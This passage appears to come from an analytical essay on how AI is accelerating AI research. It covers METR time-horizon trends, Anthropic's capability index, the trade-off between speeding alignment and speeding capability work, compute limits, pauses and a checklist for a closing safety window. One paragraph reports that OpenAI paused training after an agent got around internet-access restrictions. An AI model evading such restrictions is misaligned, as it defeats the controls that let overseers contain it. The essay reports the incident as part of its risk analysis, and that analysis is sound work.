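METR measured a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. If time horizons follow the index, a pace 1.9 times as fast would cut that to 69 days, or 2.3 months, and the window would close at the end of March 2027. Dividing the newer estimate of 3.6 months by 1.9 would be a mistake, because that estimate already includes models from 2026.

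Even the March date may be too early. *The Real World vs the Graphs* points out that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with the leading models. The window closes when the best model from any developer reaches the upper edge, and a company that is catching up doesn't bring that date forward until it takes the lead.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

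METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed, again with great uncertainty, that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant and couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though they saw "signs of life".

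In informal Slack polls, the company's staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a similar survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

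A twelvefold gain for individuals can still fit with a twofold gain for the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the overall speed-up to the help researchers must be getting. She is the same Ajeya Cotra who wrote about effective horizon length in 2020. She now works at METR but took no part in the study. Her calculation has three steps:

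1. A model's capability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of its algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, or 4 to 9 times.
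3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After several months at the faster pace, the necessary increase in labour may be about tenfold.

Cotra notes that ten is close to the twelve that staff reported. This is only loose support, because small changes in her assumptions move the result a lot and the polls may be badly wrong.

Her second step also assumes that computing power for experiments didn't grow faster than before. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but experiments use computing power too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

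software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour would have to rise 3.5-fold to double progress on its own. If research compute rises at the same rate, doubling both is enough, and compute contributes 45% of the gain. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

This shows Anthropic's incentives, while METR saw figures on what the company did. But the two estimates conflict less than they seem to. In Tadepalli's account, the company buys the extra computing power because AI has made its researchers more productive, so AI is an indirect cause. The distinction matters most to regulators, who could limit research compute directly, as Tadepalli suggests.

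According to *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano go further and find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave AI's contribution open. If they are right, the pace should fall back once spending stops accelerating. On METR's account, better models could make researchers even faster, who would then produce better models sooner.

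The process could begin without being able to sustain itself. Naam estimates in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On a simple reading, each gain in capability now leads to a further gain only a tenth to a fifth as large. Together, the later gains would add 11% to 25% to the first one before the effect died out.

A single doubling of the pace is compatible with Naam's argument, because AI could make research twice as fast without speeding it up further. In the formula, D would fall once and r would stay at 1. Cotra's third step gives a reason for r to rise above 1, since AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace. She nevertheless expects that help to grow quickly enough for the acceleration to compound.

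Earlier forecasts are a reason for some caution about Naam's estimate. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. Naam says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

### Assistants that shorten their own window

AI assistants speed up alignment research, but they also bring forward the date on which their successors become too dangerous. Suppose AI makes capability research a times as fast and alignment research b times as fast. A window that would have lasted W months now lasts W/a, and the alignment research done in it is worth:

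W × b/a

With a = 1.9, a 15.6-month window shrinks to 8.2 months. At the 1.5-fold speed-up used earlier as the lower edge for mixed projects, the shorter window yields 12.3 months' worth of alignment research. People working without AI would have produced 15.6 months' worth in the original window, so the assistants leave alignment research worse off.

The result depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. If AI caused 80% of it, AI alone has made capability research about 1.7 times as fast, and the assistants still do more harm than good. If AI caused just under half, the speedup from AI is about 1.45 times, and the harm and good almost cancel.

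A laboratory can influence this ratio by reserving more of its agents and research compute for alignment, or by working first on the problems that a program can score, where agents have helped most. Otherwise capability research probably benefits more, because its results are easier to check.

### Models that only the developer can use

Developers have better models than the public ones on METR's chart. The Indian Express names three unreleased Anthropic models from METR's study. The first, Model 2, finished training in July, the next in August or September, and the last in September or October. So Anthropic had Model 2 for at least three months before METR published.

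Leaving out such models can hide a change of pace. Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7, and Infobae explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models. thezvi notes that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration.

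At 3.6 months per doubling, a three-month lead equals 0.8 doublings. If the best public model has a horizon of 40 hours, the best internal model would have one of about 70 hours. An internal model would then reach the 160-hour edge in March 2027, three months before a public model.

A delay between a developer's first use of a model and its release shortens the window for researchers at universities and small organisations. Assistants become useful to them only on release, but the danger begins when the developer first runs a model beyond the upper edge. A three-month delay cuts their window from 15.6 months to 12.6 months. The developer's own alignment researchers lose no time, because they also get the useful models early.

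### Limits on growth

The resources behind AI's growth could also run short. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has increased 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. That is ten doublings, or about one every five months.

Part of this growth was possible because chip factories and training data already existed. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to chips for AI. Developers also had huge quantities of digital text to train on. Once the existing factories have switched, the industry has to build new ones. New data centres also need electricity, and power stations and grid connections take years to build.

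Money doesn't seem to be the limit yet. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power, but physical limits, such as a shortage of chip factories, could still slow growth while companies have plenty to spend.

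These limits will probably come too late to lengthen the window. METR's tentative finding of no bottleneck covers the 12 months to November 2027. At the current pace, the window closes five months before that period ends.

Growth in reinforcement learning could slow sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this training takes 1% of a developer's computing budget and doubles every two months, while the whole budget doubles every six. After about 20 months, reinforcement learning would take up the entire budget, and from then on it could double only every six months. If it has been driving the growth in time horizons, that growth should slow too.

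*METR Time Horizons* charts a scenario in which this growth slows back to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026. No such slowdown had appeared by November. METR's interval for the new task suite excludes a seven-month doubling time, and Anthropic's index was rising faster than before. But the interval is based on an average over a longer period, so it might not show a slowdown in the most recent months.

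### Pausing and pacing

Developers can also choose to slow down. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the part of its reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, and said it would resume only with additional safeguards.

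These pauses gave OpenAI time to improve its controls but have done little to lengthen the window. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Even if every developer had paused for two weeks, the closing date would have moved by only two weeks, about an eighth of a doubling time.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a broader proposal in an essay on 12 September. He urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with it. Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

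So far the proposal has affected outside access to the companies more than the pace of their work. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work within the leading laboratories, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had received such access by 15 October. They have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, though not to customer data or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

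This arrangement, which is separate from the study that Anthropic heavily redacted, should make the next acceleration easier to spot. But evaluators can't slow a company down by themselves. Critics find it contradictory that Anthropic calls for slower progress while its own models improve twice as fast as before. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public in November, which gave it a strong commercial reason not to fall behind.

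If every leading developer halved its pace starting in mid-November 2026, the remaining two doublings would take 14.4 months, and the window would close in late January 2028. If only one developer slowed down, it would have more time to study its own models, but the others would still reach the upper edge, and the danger that comes with it, on the original date.

A pause is most valuable when assistants are useful but not yet too dangerous. At a 1.5-fold speed-up, alignment researchers could do nine months' work in a six-month pause, compared with six months' work without useful assistants. But if the window's upper edge is a working week, which is the central estimate, GPT-6 Astra has already reached it. Developers would then have to restrict what existing models can do as well as stop training new ones.

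### Signs that the window is closing

The checklist uses measures that METR or the developers have published. The thresholds in the last column are rough because nobody knows exactly where the upper edge of the safe window lies.

The share of research that Claude leads is especially important to watch. In Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, quoted by thezvi, Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, about when METR's trend reaches 160 hours. OpenAI's success rate is harder to interpret, because a rise would also mean its agents are more useful to alignment researchers. A rise would be a worse sign if the agents still failed at judgment tasks such as designing evaluations.

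One entry refers to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". It requires capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI to be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

| Measure | Value in late 2026 | Sign that the window is closing |
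|---|---|---|
| Best 50% horizon on METR's TH2 tasks | about a working week (GPT-6 Astra) | 160 hours or more |
| Doubling time on TH2 | 3.6 months (interval 2.1 to 4.9) | below 2 months |
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index, compared with the rate before October 2025 | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | above 3 times |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads | 26% in August | more than half |
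| AI's independent contributions to model training at Anthropic | "signs of life", none highly significant | a first highly significant contribution |
| Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration | "may imminently meet" | Anthropic confirms that it has met it |
| OpenAI agents' success without human help on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 35% in October | above 50%, with no matching progress on judgment tasks |
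| OpenAI's highest rating for self-improvement | High (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Critical |
| Time an Anthropic model has existed without a public release | at least three months (Model 2) | six months or more |
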